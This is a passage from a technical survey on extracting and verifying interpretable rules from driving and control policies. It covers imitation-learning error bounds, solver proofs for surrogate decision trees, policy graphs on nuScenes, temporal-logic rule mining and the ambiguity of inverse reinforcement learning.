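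Dangerous scenes are rare, so random tests mostly miss them. If a child steps out between parked cars in one scene in a million, a random sample of 10,000 scenes has only a 1% chance of containing such a scene. Showing that the rules agree with the network in at least 99% of these scenes would take 300 of them, and collecting those at random would take about 300 million scenes. That is more than 8,000 hours of driving, even if every frame counted as independent. A simulator can produce 300 such scenes in an afternoon, but the 99% bound then covers only the kinds of children and parked cars that the simulator generates.

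*VESPA* (König, Marton and colleagues, 2026) reports a real case of this problem in trees tested on cart-pole, a standard control task in which a moving cart has to keep a pole upright. One tree failed from only 12 of 100 million sampled starting states, so a test of 1,000 episodes would have had about a 1 in 8,000 chance of including a failure.

### Small errors can compound

Plain imitation lets a copy drift into unfamiliar scenes, and Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, put a number on the damage. Let T be the number of steps in a drive, let each step cost between 0 and 1, and let ε be the share of the network's own states in which the copy chooses a different action. Then

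cost of the copy ≤ cost of the network + T²ε.

The copy could leave the network's path at any of T steps, with a probability of at most ε at each, so the probability that it ever leaves is at most Tε. After leaving, it could incur the maximum penalty of 1 on each of at most T remaining steps.

A one-minute drive has 600 steps. If the copy disagrees in 1% of states, the bound T²ε is 3,600 bad steps, which is useless because the drive has only 600 steps. If it disagrees in 0.01% of states, the bound is 36 bad steps, or 3.6 seconds.

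Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite an example of this growth in which a copy predicts a sequence and takes its own previous output as an input. If the copy errs 1% of the time when that input is correct, their formula gives about 275 mistakes in 600 steps, rather than 6, because one mistake makes the next input wrong and the copy then stays wrong until another mistake cancels the first. A driving rule that depends on the car's current speed contains a similar loop.

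The picture improves if ε is instead the error rate on the states that the copy itself reaches. In that case

cost of the copy ≤ cost of the network + uTε,

where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the network takes over immediately afterwards. If the network can always recover within five steps, u is about 5, and a copy with a 1% error rate adds at most 30 bad steps to the one-minute drive. If one wrong action can ruin the rest of the drive, u can be as large as T and the bound is quadratic again.

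DAgger collects the data this requires, but its guarantee of a low ε doesn't cover trees. The guarantee also needs a number of training rounds that grows roughly with uT. The inequality holds for any copy, however it was trained, so an engineer can let a finished tree drive in a simulator, measure how often it disagrees with the network, and use that rate as ε.

Foster, Block and Misra (2024) later showed in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that training with a logarithmic loss can give linear growth in T even for copies trained only on recordings, provided the original policy is deterministic and doesn't change over time. Their main analysis assumes that some model of the chosen type can match the original exactly. A small tree usually can't match a large network, so this result is of little help for rule extraction.

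Steering is harder because it is continuous. A copy almost never outputs exactly the network's steering angle, so its ε in the formulas above is close to 100%. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that the error while driving can exceed the training error by a factor that grows exponentially with T, even in systems that naturally damp out disturbances. The proof covers smooth, deterministic copies, such as a linear steering formula, that are trained only on recordings, without knowledge of the system's dynamics. Engineers extracting rules can usually avoid these conditions by querying the network and running a simulator. The paper also shows that simple imitation works when the recordings spread widely enough around the expert's usual path, which supports adding noise while recording.

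### Different rules can fit equally well

Their proof of exponential growth uses two possible systems that both fit the recordings. Different rules can also fit the same recordings. Suppose every recording comes from a town where cars travel at 10 metres per second. The rules "brake if the gap is below 30 metres" and "brake if the gap is below three seconds of travel" then agree in every scene. But at 20 metres per second with a gap of 45 metres, the first rule has the car hold its speed, while the second has it brake because the gap is only 2.25 seconds.

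With two possible actions, the number of rule sets that match the network on every test scene doubles with each combination of predicates missing from those scenes. Five yes-or-no predicates allow 32 combinations. If the test scenes contain 20 of them, a rule set could assign "brake" or "hold" to each of the other 12, so 2¹² = 4,096 different rule sets have a fidelity of 100%. For any missing combination, half of these rule sets assign "brake" and half assign "hold". Choosing the shortest one is convenient, but the network wasn't trained to follow short rules.

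Anyone who can run the network can settle such cases by finding a scene where two candidate rules differ and checking what the network does there, but only if someone has already thought of both rules. In the example above, a single simulated scene at 20 metres per second is enough.

### How a solver checks every branch

Verification is much easier for trees than for networks because each leaf covers a simple region. If every split compares one input with a threshold, the region is a box, and the action is the same everywhere in it. To prove that a tree never holds speed in some dangerous region, a solver checks that no leaf with the action "hold" has a box that overlaps it. Checking a finite number of leaves is enough because together they cover every possible state.

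The braking rule that VIPER's loop produced from eight made-up scenes is to brake if the closing speed is above 2.5 m/s and the gap is below 47.5 m, and otherwise hold speed. A solver checking whether this rule always brakes when the car is closing on a vehicle less than 10 m ahead would immediately return a counterexample, such as a gap of 5 m and a closing speed of 2 m/s. The rule matched the network in all eight scenes, but none of them included a slow approach at short range.

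Many safety properties concern what happens over time, so the solver also needs a model of how the car moves. Suppose braking lowers the closing speed by 2 m/s every second, and the car starts with a gap of 40 to 50 m and a closing speed of 3 to 4 m/s. The rule's threshold splits these starting states into two boxes, and the solver moves each one forward a second at a time:

| | Starting gap below 47.5 m | Starting gap of 47.5 m or more |
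|---|---|---|
| First second | brake | hold |
| State after it | gap 36–44.5 m, closing at 1–2 m/s | gap 43.5–47 m, closing at 3–4 m/s |
| Next second | hold | brake |
| State after it | gap 34–43.5 m, closing at 1–2 m/s | gap 39.5–44 m, closing at 1–2 m/s |

From then on, the closing speed stays below the threshold, so the rule never brakes again. After ten seconds, the gap is still at least 18 m in every case, and the solver has proved that the car is safe for that long. The earliest collisions happen in the nineteenth second, and the car eventually hits the vehicle ahead in every case.

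König and colleagues use this method. A box can contain combinations that no starting state leads to, such as a gap of 36 m with a closing speed of 1 m/s after the first second. The method can therefore raise false alarms, but a verdict of "safe" is a proof.

Another approach writes a single logical formula that is true when the start is allowed, every step follows the tree and the dynamics, and a failure occurs. If a solver shows that no values satisfy the formula, the tree is safe. Any values it finds describe a failure step by step.

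### Proofs for Pong, cart-pole and racing

Bastani and colleagues used such formulas to check trees that VIPER had extracted. They had no model of the dynamics of Atari Pong, so they built a simpler game in which a paddle has to keep a ball from hitting the bottom of the screen. To show that the paddle never misses, they only needed to prove that a ball starting in the upper half always returns there within 40 steps, because the same argument applies again after each return.

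The extracted tree had 31 nodes and played perfectly in testing, but the solver Z3 found that when the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle moved back and forth and could miss it. Adding one node with a safer action fixed the problem, and so did making the paddle slightly longer. In both cases, Z3 then proved that the controller never loses. Each check took less than five seconds.

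The result for cart-pole is weaker. Z3 proved in 1.5 seconds that a tree with a single threshold keeps the pole up. The proof covers only ten steps of a 200-step episode, applies only to starting states close to upright, and uses a linear approximation of the physics.

For Atari Pong itself, Bastani and colleagues proved only how far the inputs could move from a given state before the action changed, which requires no model of the game. They tested five states, and each proof took less than three seconds. For a neural network, a leading verifier of the time took between 12 and 649 seconds on four of those states and gave no answer for the fifth within an hour.

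The proofs for the TORCS racing programs are also modest. Verma and colleagues proved that the acceleration command is smooth in the sense that if the last few engine-speed readings change by less than 0.006 in total, the command changes by less than 0.49 from one step to the next. They proved a similar limit of 0.11 for a steering program. They also proved that the acceleration command always stays between −54.53 and 53.03, but admit that this isn't very useful because the simulator cuts off extreme commands. None of these results addresses whether the car stays on the track. Proving that would require a model of how the car responds to its controls.

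### Longer proofs and larger trees

König and colleagues re-examined cart-pole with a verifier that can check more steps ahead. They checked three VIPER trees and three policies trained directly as trees, all with nearly perfect scores. All six passed the ten-step check, which confirms the earlier result, but none passed for 200 steps, and one was provably safe for only 27. For two of the VIPER trees, they also found actual episodes that end in failure, so the failed checks for those two were not false alarms.

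They then retrained trees from the states that led to failures. On cart-pole, this raised the average proven horizon from 63.8 steps to at least 92.7, and computer memory was the main obstacle to proving longer horizons. In a simpler task, where a car must swing back and forth to get out of a valley, 53 of 60 runs ended with a proof that the car reaches the top within 200 steps from every starting position. These proofs require more computing resources with each number used to describe the state. Cart-pole has four such numbers, while a road scene with ten other vehicles has about forty just for their positions and velocities.

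The drone study's trees are much larger, with about 1,800 internal nodes each. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (published in June 2026) translates them into models for PRISM, a program that calculates the probability of an event over all reachable states. Five drones had to find three targets on a 20 × 20 grid, and the study checked 18 properties in 52 minutes. The trees met 16, including all five safety limits, with a collision probability of 0.3% against a permitted 1%. The other two required the drones to find all the targets often enough and to divide the work clearly enough. For human auditors, the study suggests extracting the parts of a tree that lead to collision-prone leaves. These parts have 8 to 15 nodes.

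This guarantee is looser than the one for toy Pong. PRISM checked the drones in pairs and used statistics from 1,000 recorded runs to represent the behaviour of the others. For seven drones, the study estimates that errors in these statistics could add up to 1.68 percentage points over all pairs. It describes the total as still well below the 1% limit, although an error of that size would exceed the limit on its own.

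### From the surrogate to the network

Bastani and colleagues say in a footnote that the original network didn't have the failure found in toy Pong, and that they can't know whether it has others. The solver had found a fault in the extracted tree. Fixing it made the tree a better controller but couldn't reveal anything new about the network.

A simple inequality connects the two. Consider a rule about single decisions, such as "never drive on at an occupied crosswalk", and take the states that the network reaches in its own driving. Whenever the network breaks the rule, either the surrogate chooses the same action and breaks it too, or the two disagree. Therefore

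network's violation rate ≤ surrogate's violation rate + disagreement rate,

with all three rates measured on the network's own states.

If a solver has proved that the surrogate never breaks the crosswalk rule, and the surrogate's fidelity is 99%, then the network breaks the rule in at most 1% of all scenes. But if only 1% of scenes contain an occupied crosswalk, the network could fail to stop in every one of them, and both the proof and the fidelity figure would still hold.

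If the surrogate fails in a share p of episodes, the network fails in at most p + Hε of them, where H is the number of steps per episode and ε is the rate at which the two disagree. This holds because they behave identically until they first disagree, and the probability of any disagreement in an episode is at most Hε. For the drones, p is 0.3%, H is 200 and ε is 2.1%, so the upper bound on the network's failure rate is 420%, which guarantees nothing. To get Hε down to 1%, the tree could disagree with the network only once in 20,000 decisions, but it disagreed about once in 48.

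The drone study acknowledges that its bound is uninformative and instead ran the original networks for 10,000 episodes. The networks collided in 0.2% of episodes, close to the 0.3% calculated for the trees. This is reassuring, but it is a direct test of the networks, with the usual sampling limits, and its validity doesn't depend on the trees.

### Driving with the surrogate

One way to close the gap is to replace the network with the surrogate, so that the proof covers the policy that drives the car. The surrogate can drive worse than the network, as the TORCS program did with its slower laps. Al-Tamari and Kadour warn that the rapid switching of their pendulum tree could wear out real hardware, and suggest smoothing its output with a filter. The filter would then be part of the controller, so any proof would have to include it.

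The proof also doesn't cover the detectors that supply the tree's inputs.

A compromise is to keep the network and let a verified component change or reject its unsafe actions, much as Waymo's validation layer checks trajectories. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) reports that researchers have demonstrated this kind of shielding mainly in small tasks with discrete actions. None of these arrangements explains what the network has learned, although they may make an explanation less urgent.

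### Bounding the disagreement region by region

Explaining the network itself requires measuring its disagreement with the surrogate in the scenes a rule covers, so that easy motorway scenes don't affect the result. The inequality above also holds within any group of scenes, such as all occupied crosswalks or all scenes that reach the same leaf. If the surrogate provably stops at every occupied crosswalk and agrees with the network in 99.9% of those scenes, the network fails to stop in at most 0.1% of them.

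The drone study found that 68% of the disagreements between the tree and the network occurred in crowded areas and only 7% within two grid cells of another drone. It uses this to explain why the safety results carried over so well. But the disagreement rate in those near-collision states matters more than their share of all disagreements. That 7% amounts to about 0.15% of all decisions. If near-collision states account for 10% of all decisions, the tree and the network disagree on 1.5% of those decisions, but if they account for only 1%, the rate is 15%.

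Sampling every region requires many scenes. Showing that disagreement in a single leaf is at most 1% takes 300 scenes without a disagreement. For a tree with 1,801 leaves, showing this for all of them at once with 95% confidence takes about 1,050 scenes per leaf, or 1.9 million in total. A simulator could generate that many, and it would make sense to start with the leaves where a mistake could injure someone.

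A neural network verifier could replace sampling by checking the network directly. It calculates a range that contains every possible output for a given region of inputs. If the range is too wide to decide the question, the verifier splits the region and checks each part. For one leaf of a surrogate, it could prove that the network always chooses that leaf's action, which would mean the disagreement there is zero. In the worst case, the number of splits grows exponentially.

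Related tools map the regions in which a network chooses unsafe actions. Marzari and colleagues present a comparison in which an exact method took 6,352 seconds on a small collision-avoidance benchmark, while approximate methods covered about 90% of the unsafe region in less than 13 seconds. For cart-pole and a simulated moon lander, the approximate methods covered only about three-quarters of it. The tested networks were small and fully connected. Applying these methods to transformers, the architecture behind many recent driving models, is still an open problem, as is using them to analyze rare events over long drives.

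Camera input also makes verification harder. A verifier needs its region defined as a mathematical set of inputs, and nobody can write down the set of all images that show a pedestrian at a crosswalk. It can check a set of slightly altered copies of one image, but the resulting guarantee covers only that scene.

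## Rules inferred from recorded driving

Comparing each leaf of a surrogate tree with the network requires running the network. Accident investigators, regulators and rival companies often have only a log of what a car sensed and did, but some methods need only that log. Policy graphs count which actions follow which scenes, temporal-logic mining fits statements about timing, and inverse reinforcement learning looks for an objective that would make the recorded driving a good choice.

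### Policy graphs

In a policy graph, the nodes are scenes described by predicates and the edges are actions with estimated probabilities. To build one, an analyst translates every recorded moment into predicate values, then counts how often each action and each next scene follows a given scene. If a car met the scene "moving slowly, crosswalk ahead, pedestrian ahead" 50 times and braked 40 times, the estimated probability of braking there is 80%. The probability of each next scene is estimated the same way, so the graph covers both the driver's choices and how the traffic responds. Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues (2024), in *Intention-aware policy graphs*, stress that the method doesn't need access to the policy's code, reward or training data.

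*Explaining Autonomous Vehicles with Intention-aware Policy Graphs* (Montese, Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to 830 drives from nuScenes, a public dataset recorded in Boston and Singapore. Each drive lasts about 20 seconds, with two frames per second. Eleven predicates describe a scene. Four cover the car's speed, steering, alignment with the lane and progress along it. One gives the car's direction at the next intersection, and the other six record whether a stop or yield area, a crosswalk, a traffic light, a pedestrian, a two-wheeler or some other relevant object is nearby. The actions are idling, going straight, accelerating, braking, turning, and combinations of these.

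The predicates' values can combine into 122,880 different scenes, most of which never occur in the recordings. Montese (2024), in the thesis *Policy Graphs and Theory of Mind for Explainable Autonomous Driving*, used the same 830 drives and the same eleven kinds of predicate to build a graph with 2,153 nodes, or about 15 recorded frames per node on average. Many of the estimated probabilities must therefore be based on only a few frames.

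### Desires and intentions

Each edge of the graph covers only half a second, so Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues add "desires" and "intentions" to describe behaviour over longer periods. Both terms are borrowed from psychology but defined with simple arithmetic.

A desire consists of a set of scenes and a set of actions that would fulfil the desire there. For "let a pedestrian cross at a crosswalk", the scenes are those in which the car is moving near a crosswalk with a pedestrian ahead, and the actions are braking and stopping. The analyst writes these definitions by hand. The intention in scene s is then the probability that the car will reach one of the desire's scenes and take a fulfilling action there:

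intention(s) = sum over all paths from s to a desire scene of P(path) × P(fulfilling action in the last scene)

Each path ends at the first desire scene it reaches, so the sum counts no fulfilment twice.

A made-up graph with three nodes shows the calculation. In node A the car is on open road, in node B it is moving towards a crosswalk with a pedestrian ahead, and in node C it has passed the crosswalk or turned off, and the recording ends. Suppose 100 recordings start in A and contain these transitions:

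| From | Action | To | Count | Share of visits to the starting node |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | go straight | A | 100 | 50% |
| A | go straight | B | 60 | 30% |
| A | turn | C | 40 | 20% |
| B | brake | C | 48 | 80% |
| B | go straight | C | 12 | 20% |

In B, the intention to let the pedestrian cross is 0.8, the probability of braking. In C it is zero. From A, the car can reach B directly, or after one more step in A, or after two, and so on. These paths have a total probability of

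0.3 + 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5² × 0.3 + … = 0.3 ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 0.6,

so the intention in A is 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. That is correct for these recordings, since the car braked for a pedestrian in 48 of the 100.

Montese and colleagues attribute an intention to the car only where the intention's value is above a threshold, which they set at 0.5. They report the share of recorded moments with an attributed intention and the average intention value in those moments. The made-up recordings contain 360 moments: 200 in A, 60 in B and 100 in C. At a threshold of 0.5, only B qualifies, so the car has the intention 17% of the time, with an 80% probability of fulfilling it. At a threshold of 0.4, A also qualifies, and the two figures become 72% and 55%.

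The threshold also hides exceptions. The car drove on without braking in 12 of the 60 encounters, so "ignore the pedestrian" has an intention value of 0.2 in B. Because this is below the threshold, the summary would report no unsafe intention.

### The nuScenes results

| Desire | Share of time attributed | Probability of fulfilment |
|---|---|---|
| Any desire | 75.7% | 92.0% |
| Any safe desire | 75.4% | 91.6% |
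| Any unsafe desire | 6.2% | 85.9% |
| Let a pedestrian cross at a crosswalk | 1.0% | 83.6% |
| Approach a stop sign correctly (daytime) | 2.6% | 83.6% |
| Ignore a stop sign (daytime) | 3.6% | 90.1% |

Montese and colleagues overstate what the top row shows when they conclude both that most of the car's behaviour is interpretable and that the explanations are reliable.

The 92.0% is an average of intention values from the same recordings that produced the graph, not a result from new drives. The calculation leaves out every value of 0.5 or less, so the average could not have been below 50%. Montese's thesis also tests a simpler graph, with eight predicates, on unseen drives. She built it from 518 drives in good visibility and tested it on 58 others. The negative log-likelihood for the actions was 77.8 per drive. If the logarithms are natural and a drive has about 40 actions, the graph gave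 the driver's actual action a probability of about 14% on a geometric average, compared with 10% for guessing evenly among the ten possible actions. Scenes missing from the graph probably account for much of the low probability, because the thesis suggests giving them a tiny probability such as 0.00001, but new scenes are where a general rule would be useful.

The 75.7% figure depends heavily on the list of desires. In the thesis, a first list covered only about 32% of the time. After Montese revised the desires and some of the predicates, coverage of the same driving rose to 81.2%, with 95.2% fulfilment and 1.4% unsafe intentions.

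One desire, lane keeping, also accounts for most of the attributed intentions. It applies whenever the car is moving forward, aligned with its lane and not about to turn. Going straight, accelerating and braking all fulfil it, and the car can hardly do anything else in the next half second. The desire is so broad that it overlaps with unsafe ones. For example, a car that drives straight past a stop sign is also keeping its lane. The totals in the table suggest that such overlap is common. Safe intentions are attributed 75.4% of the time and unsafe ones 6.2%, which adds up to 81.6%, but only 75.7% of the time has any attributed intention. Safe and unsafe intentions must therefore coincide about 5.9% of the time, which is nearly all of the time with an unsafe intention.

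By contrast, the crosswalk rule rests on little data. The 830 drives total about 4.6 hours, and 1.0% of that is less than three minutes.

### Stop signs, traffic lights and a repeated number

Montese and colleagues report the same fulfilment figure, 83.6%, for three desires: letting pedestrians cross at a crosswalk, approaching a stop sign and approaching a traffic light. Their one table of these metrics covers only stop signs, and it confirms the figure for daytime drives. The other two figures could match it by chance, but they could also be copying errors and need checking before anyone relies on them.

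The confirmed figure of 83.6% covers only scenes where slowing down was already the likely outcome, so it isn't the share of all stop signs at which the car slowed down. The thesis counts all scenes with the car moving near a stop sign, and the car braked or stopped in 45.2% of them. Near traffic lights, at medium or high speed, it braked in 32.7% of scenes. The dataset doesn't record the colour of the light, so the desire treats every light as red and driving through a green light counts as a failure. More recordings of the same kind would not fix this, as in the earlier fidelity example, where the light colour was also missing.

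In daytime, the car ignored stop signs more often than it approached them correctly. Montese and colleagues suggest rolling stops, in which a driver slows down and checks for traffic without stopping completely. That may be part of the reason, but the thesis's definition of "ignore" offers a less worrying explanation. It covers any scene in which the car is moving near a stop sign without braking, so it could include a driver who has stopped correctly and is pulling away. It could also include gentle coasting towards the sign, because the thesis only counts a deceleration of at least 0.3 m/s² as braking. Finally, nuScenes doesn't record which way a stop sign faces. The thesis compensates by checking whether the stop line belongs to the car's own stretch of road, but it skips this check at junctions, so a sign meant for a side street might count against a car on the main road.

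For night driving, the graph contained no intention either to approach or to ignore a stop sign. Montese and colleagues mention three possible causes: the vehicle's vision, errors in the labels, and a lack of stop signs where the night drives took place. "Approach" and "ignore" apply to the same scenes and together cover every possible action, so wherever the car moves near a stop sign, at least one of the two intentions must be 0.5 or higher. Barring exact ties, finding neither means that the night recordings contain no such scene. Poor vision in the dark can't have caused this, because the stop sign predicate comes from the map, so the night drives evidently passed no stop sign that was on the map.

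The map caused a different problem in a drive that Montese and colleagues examined closely. The car began to change lanes to the left soon after joining a main road, but the corresponding intention appeared only later. They traced the delay to a section of lane divider missing from the map. Later in the same drive, another car cut in and the driver braked. The method's explanation for braking there was that it served a lane change to the left, because it had a 20% probability of raising that intention by 0.008. The list of desires didn't include avoiding a collision, so the method couldn't return the obvious explanation.

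The predicate for the car's direction at the next intersection also leaks future information. Because nuScenes doesn't record planned routes, Montese, in her thesis, filled in the predicate by checking which way the car eventually went and copying that direction back to earlier frames. A graph with this predicate will predict turns well, partly because its inputs already contain them. For a learned policy that receives a route, the analyst could use that route instead.

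### Who drove the cars

*nuScenes Revisited* (Fong, Liong and colleagues, 2025), written by the dataset's creators, states that the recording vehicles were "driven non-autonomously by expert drivers". It is understandable that people think the cars drove themselves, because the same paper describes the data as coming from a fully autonomous vehicle, and nuTonomy had used the same cars for its self-driving taxi trial in Singapore.

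The rules that Montese and colleagues found describe human driving rather than a learned policy, so a detection failure in a self-driving system cannot explain them.

The method could be applied to a learned policy by letting the policy drive, in a simulator or on a road, and building the graph from those logs. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues cite earlier work that did this for agents trained by reinforcement learning in a cooperative task, then used the graph to choose actions and got behaviour comparable to the original agent's. They also warn that attributing intentions to an opaque agent can be dangerous, though they consider it useful enough to do anyway. For a car, it is safer to read "intends to let the pedestrian cross" as "will probably brake, judging by similar recorded scenes".

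### Fitting rules about timing

A policy graph has no direct way to express "brakes within two seconds". Signal temporal logic, a formal language for statements about quantities that change over time, does. A following-distance rule might be

always (gap < d → within t seconds: braking),

which means that whenever the gap to the car ahead is below d metres, braking must occur within the next t seconds. If the analyst fixes the form of the statement and leaves d and t open, the result is a template for parameter fitting. *A Data-driven, Falsification-based Model of Human Driver Behavior* (2019) uses such templates to separate human from non-human driving.

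Fitting uses a score called robustness, which measures the margin by which a recording satisfies or violates a formula. For the formula "the gap always stays above 10 metres", a drive whose smallest gap is 14 metres scores +4, and one whose smallest gap is 7 metres scores −3. "And" takes the smaller of two scores, "or" takes the larger, and "always" takes the smallest score over time.

The fit has to be tight, meaning that the recordings only just satisfy the formula. Maximising robustness alone would give useless rules such as "the gap always stays above −1,000 metres", which scores very well on every drive.

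Tightness still leaves a choice. Suppose a car closes in on slower vehicles at 5 metres per second in three made-up recordings, and starts to brake at gaps of 32, 26 and 21 metres. It keeps braking until the gap opens up again. With d = 40 metres, the slowest reaction comes 3.8 seconds after the gap falls below d, since (40 − 21) ÷ 5 = 3.8. Other values of d give other limits:

| Gap threshold d | Smallest t that fits all three recordings |
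|---|---|
| 40 m | 3.8 s |
| 30 m | 1.8 s |
| 21 m | 0 s |

All three rules are true of the recordings, and none of their limits could be tighter without making the rule false. Yet a passenger would get rather different impressions of the same driving if an engineer reported that the car "brakes within four seconds at 40 metres" or that it "is always braking by 21 metres". Each limit also depends only on the latest reaction, so one distracted moment or sensor error can change the whole rule.

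*Mining Road Traffic Rules with Signal Temporal Logic and Grammar-Based Genetic Programming* (Pigozzi, Medvet and Nenzi, 2021) searches for the form of the rule as well as its numbers. The data covered 5,678 vehicles over 19,679 frames, with positions and speeds but no labels for good or bad driving. The search starts with random formulas, then repeatedly mutates and recombines them and discards the worst. It favours formulas whose robustness is close to zero across all vehicles, and it limits their length and nesting so that people can read them.

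This search selects formulas whose robustness values are close to zero, even if some are negative, so it can choose a formula that some vehicles violate. For example, if three cars drive steadily at 8, 10 and 12 m/s, "speed at most 12" has robustness values of 4, 2 and 0, an average distance of 2 from zero. "Speed at most 10" has values of 2, 0 and −2, an average distance of about 1.3. The search therefore chooses the second formula, although the fastest car always violates it. Such a formula describes typical traffic, and an engineer who needs a limit that always holds should check for violations separately.

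Pigozzi and colleagues also studied traffic in general rather than a single driver. A rule that fits thousands of vehicles may not closely fit any one of them, and it wouldn't identify the policy of a self-driving car among them.

*FLoRA* (Xiong, Eappen and Jagannathan, 2025) uses its learned rules to control a car. Many planners propose several trajectories and then score them to choose one. *FLoRA* learns the scoring rules from human driving in nuPlan, a larger dataset from the makers of nuScenes. People supply the predicates, such as a safe time to collision or a comfortable acceleration, each with an adjustable threshold. The program gives each predicate a truth value between −1 and 1 and considers every pair of predicates (45 pairs for ten predicates). Gradient training then selects the thresholds, the "and" and "or" connections, and whether a condition must hold always or only at some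 point.

When all the training examples show good driving, a rule that accepts everything fits them perfectly. One remedy is to add penalties that shrink the set of behaviour the rule accepts. If-then rules have a similar weakness. The rule "if the car approaches a stop sign, it eventually stops" is true of every recording without a stop sign, so a high score across a dataset may mostly reflect how rarely the condition occurs.

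In closed-loop simulations, the learned rules selected better trajectories than expert-written rules and neural scoring models did. The rules evaluated each proposed trajectory over the next four seconds, in 80 steps. This evaluation assumed that the other cars' movements during that time were known, but a real car would have to predict them.

Xiong and colleagues extract rules that summarize how humans drive, and the car then uses those rules to select a trajectory. The rules therefore explain exactly how the car chooses among the proposed trajectories, but not how the network proposes them. If every proposed trajectory goes through an occupied crosswalk, even a perfect scoring rule can only select the least bad one.

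Simulation can also provide the negative examples that road recordings lack. Nesterini, Bartocci and colleagues (2025) generated simulated runs and mined them for short formulas that predict, from observable sensor data, when a system is about to violate a safety property. They tested this in two autonomous-driving cases. A safety engineer may find such a formula more useful than a description of what the system normally does.

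### Explaining behaviour by an objective

Inverse reinforcement learning reverses the usual training problem. Instead of finding a policy that earns a high reward, it looks for a reward that the observed policy would earn a lot of. Most driving versions assume a weighted sum of a few features, for example

reward = w₁ × progress − w₂ × discomfort − w₃ × closeness to other cars.

The weights are then a very short global explanation. For example, a large w₃ suggests that the driver cares about distance. *Learning Driving Styles for Autonomous Vehicles from Demonstration* (Kuderer, Gulati and Burgard, 2015) used features of this kind, such as acceleration, jerk (how quickly acceleration changes), speed and distance to other vehicles.

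*Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) describes a classic experiment with a simulated car on a three-lane highway. The car travelled at a constant 25 m/s, faster than the other traffic. A person demonstrated five driving styles for two minutes each, giving 1,200 samples per style. One style avoided collisions and preferred the right lane, while another hit as many cars as possible. The features were the car's lane, including driving off the road on either side, and its distance to the nearest car in that lane. The algorithm adjusted the reward weights on these features until a policy trained with them had about the same average feature values as the demonstration. For the careful style, collisions and driving off the road received negative weights, and the right lane received a larger positive weight than the other lanes.

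These weights make sense, but Abbeel and Ng promised only that the resulting policy would perform about as well as the demonstrator. They did not promise to recover the demonstrator's real objective. A small made-up example shows why. A car behind a slower vehicle has three options:

| Option | Progress | Discomfort | Closeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold speed | 30 | 0 | 4 |
| Ease off | 25 | 1 | 1 |
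| Brake hard | 15 | 5 | 0 |

In the log, the car eased off. With weights of 1 for progress, 1 for discomfort and 3 for closeness, the three options score 18, 21 and 10, so easing off scores highest. It also scores highest with weights of 1, 10 and 6, which give 6, 9 and −35. The first set of weights describes a driver who cares more about distance than comfort, and the second describes the opposite.

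More scenes would rule out some weights, but no number of scenes in one environment removes the ambiguity completely. *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) describes the full set of rewards for which a given policy is optimal. That set always includes a reward of zero everywhere, which makes all driving equally good. Multiplying a reward by a positive number also leaves the best policy unchanged.

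Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) had already found a much larger family of equivalent rewards in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. Choose any bounded function Φ that assigns a number to each state, and add

γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state)

to the reward at every step, where γ is the usual discount factor. Over a whole drive, the additions are γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀), then γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁), and so on. Each positive term cancels the negative term that follows it, and only −Φ(s₀) remains. This depends on where the drive started and not on anything the car did, so every policy's total changes by the same amount and their ranking stays the same.

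If Φ is the gap to the car ahead, up to some maximum, the best policy under the new objective is the same as without the extra term. But the new objective appears to reward the car for opening the gap and penalize it for letting the gap shrink, so a reader would naturally conclude that the car values distance. A restricted list of features excludes many such alternative objectives, but the analyst chose the list, and that choice can't be confirmed from the data.

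All of this assumes that the driver pursues the objective perfectly. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) dropped this assumption in *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents* and showed that behaviour alone can't separate an agent's goals from its mistakes. A car that brakes late, for example, may put little weight on distance, or it may put a lot of weight on distance but judge it badly. They also showed that preferring the simplest combined explanation of goals and mistakes doesn't solve the problem. This is a serious concern for imitation-trained networks, which learn to copy actions and need not have a stable driving objective.

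*Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) gives a more hopeful result. For agents that choose better actions more often but not always, in a specific mathematical sense, it proves that the reward can be recovered up to a constant if one can find or create sufficiently different environments and observe the agent with the same reward in each.

### What a log can't settle

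If a car ahead also stopped at every crosswalk with a pedestrian in it in a driving log, no graph, formula or set of weights fitted to that log can show whether the policy responds to the pedestrian or to the other car. Finding out requires scenes where only one of them is present.

Such scenes occur naturally, but usually in small numbers. Suppose a log contains 200 occupied crosswalks, and in 190 of them a car ahead also stopped. If the policy stopped in all ten remaining scenes, it doesn't depend entirely on the car ahead. But ten successes are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of up to 26%. Those ten scenes may also have something else in common, such as light traffic and low speed, that made the policy stop.

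Logs are much better at disproving a rule than at proving one. A single reliable recording of the car driving through an occupied crosswalk refutes the rule that it always stops. Logs also show how often each scene occurs, which helps in judging where an exception would do the most harm.

If the log contains a learned policy's complete sensor input, an engineer can remove the pedestrian or the car ahead from that input, run the network again, and see whether it still stops. Nobody can replay a human driver's decision this way, and the driver may have acted on an unrecorded cue, such as eye contact with a pedestrian.

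## Testing a proposed rule by editing the scene

A researcher can test a proposed rule about pedestrians by deleting a pedestrian from a camera image and running the network again. This doesn't reveal rules that nobody has thought of, such as "the car slows down next to parked vans", and a street scene contains too many features to try them all. *GIFT* (Zablocki, Gerard and colleagues, 2026) automates both the proposing and the testing, using edited images to propose rules and further edits to test each one.

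GIFT explains image classifiers rather than driving policies, but one of its test cases is a classifier that decides from a photograph taken from a car whether the car can turn right. The figures for GIFT's experiments come from a preprint (Zablocki, Gerard and colleagues, 2024), and some of them may have changed in the journal version.

### From changed images to candidate rules

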